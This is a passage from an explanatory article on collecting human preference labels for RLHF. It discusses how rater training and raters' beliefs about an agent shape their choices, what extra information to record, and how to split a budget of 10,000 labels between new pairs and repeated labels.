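With language models, nobody can check whether the underlying values stayed the same. If a developer told raters to always choose the longer answer, the labels would follow a single score and contain no cycles, but they would not show what raters like. A good fit is therefore weak evidence of good data once the developer has trained raters to give labels that fit.

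How serious the objection is depends on which of Coyne's roles the raters play. Training raters makes sense when they stand in for the designers, but it distorts a measurement of public opinion. Clearer questions are easier to defend than formulas. For example, asking separately about accuracy and tone would stop raters from switching criteria between pairs while leaving them free to answer as they liked. A developer could then check the result by asking untrained raters to compare policies trained on the two kinds of labels, without telling them which is which.

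### What raters believe about the model

Developers influence raters even when they don't mean to. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose that people judge a sequence of actions partly by what they expect the agent to do next. For example, two raters who care equally about time and safety might both value a short road along a cliff at 10 if the car stays on it and −100 if it falls, and a longer road at 4. If one expects a 2% chance of falling, she values the short road at 7.8 and prefers it. If the other expects a 10% chance, he values it at −1 and prefers the long road.

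To test this, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people and analysed 46 in each of three groups. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of legal drives, with one faster and one more cautious drive in each pair. Those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta, the effect size, was 0.31, which means that if one person is drawn at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash is more likely to be the more cautious of the two, by 31 percentage points.

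Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, and the analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. The study is still decent evidence that beliefs can change choices, but it doesn't show how much they distort ordinary datasets. The effect is untested for chat assistants. A rater who expects a model to make mistakes might prefer a cautious answer that would annoy them if it came from an expert.

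Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters typical behaviour from the current policy before they choose. They warn that selecting examples that hide failures would manipulate raters. In their simulations, raters with accurate beliefs about the agent usually gave the best results. But when the agent took a random action 10% of the time, labels from a simulated rater who expected no errors produced a better policy than labels from one who knew the error rate.

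Raters may also choose strategically when they know that a model will learn from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach a system the norms they wanted it to have. If a developer can't tell whether raters are reporting their own judgement or teaching, it seems safer to assume the former. The survey describes work by Milli and Dragan (2020) in which mistaking reports for teaching always did more harm than the reverse.

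### What to record

A developer can ask raters for more information instead of steering them. The table lists five kinds of information and some places where researchers have collected them.

| Extra information | What it can reveal | Where it exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strength of preference | Which pairs are close, and whether stronger preferences are more stable | *HelpSteer3-Preference* |
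| Ties | Which forced choices would have come from raters who saw no difference | The human study in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* |
| Rankings of three or more | Types of rater that anonymous pairs can't identify | The InstructGPT data; *TASTE*, for images |
| Rater identity | Whether particular people differ from others in a consistent way | Community Alignment; PRISM |
| Repeated items | Wavering, if the same rater answers again; disagreement, if others do | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* for the same rater; *HelpSteer3-Preference* and *Artificial Hivemind* for different raters |

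One rater's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", so strength ratings are easiest to compare when they come from the same rater. A ranking can't contain a cycle, so a developer who wants to look for cycles has to collect judgements on the three pairs separately. Repeated judgements by the same rater are the rarest of the five methods.

### How to spend 10,000 labels

Repeated labels leave less money for new pairs. With 10,000 labels, a developer can label 10,000 pairs once or 2,000 pairs five times. The standard error of a preference probability p estimated from n labels is √( p(1 − p)/n ), which is largest when p = 0.5. For the last row of the table, half the pairs have a preference probability of 80% and the other half 20%.

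| | 10,000 pairs, one label each | 2,000 pairs, five labels each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest standard error for one pair | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Chance of recording the true majority when p = 0.8 | 80% | 94% |
| Chance of recording the true majority when p = 0.6 | 60% | 68% |
| Standard error of an average win rate | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |

Five labels are still too few to measure a single pair well. A pair that splits 3–2 could easily have a true preference probability of 40% or 80%. New pairs are more useful than extra labels on the same pairs for estimating a win rate, and probably for training a reward model too, since the network already averages over similar pairs.

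Five labels per pair are much more useful than two for identifying the kind of disagreement in a dataset. The two explanations given earlier for a 72% agreement rate differ in how often all five labels would match. If raters lean equally strongly towards one output on every pair, all five would match on about 39% of pairs. If they are unanimous on some pairs and guess on the rest, all five would match on about 47%. A developer could easily tell these explanations apart with five labels on each of 2,000 pairs, but could not do so with two labels per pair, however many pairs were labelled.

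A developer doesn't have to repeat every comparison. With 10,000 labels, one sensible plan is to spend 8,000 on pairs that are each judged once and 2,000 on 500 pairs that two raters each judge twice, some days apart. This leaves 8,500 different pairs for training. The developer could then estimate how often raters agree with themselves to within about three percentage points, and how often they agree with each other to within about four.

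If raters agree with their own earlier answers much more often than with each other, they have lasting differences, and rater-specific parameters are worth the extra labels. If the two rates are about the same, most of the disagreement comes from raters answering inconsistently, and the developer would do better to improve the question or collect more pairs.
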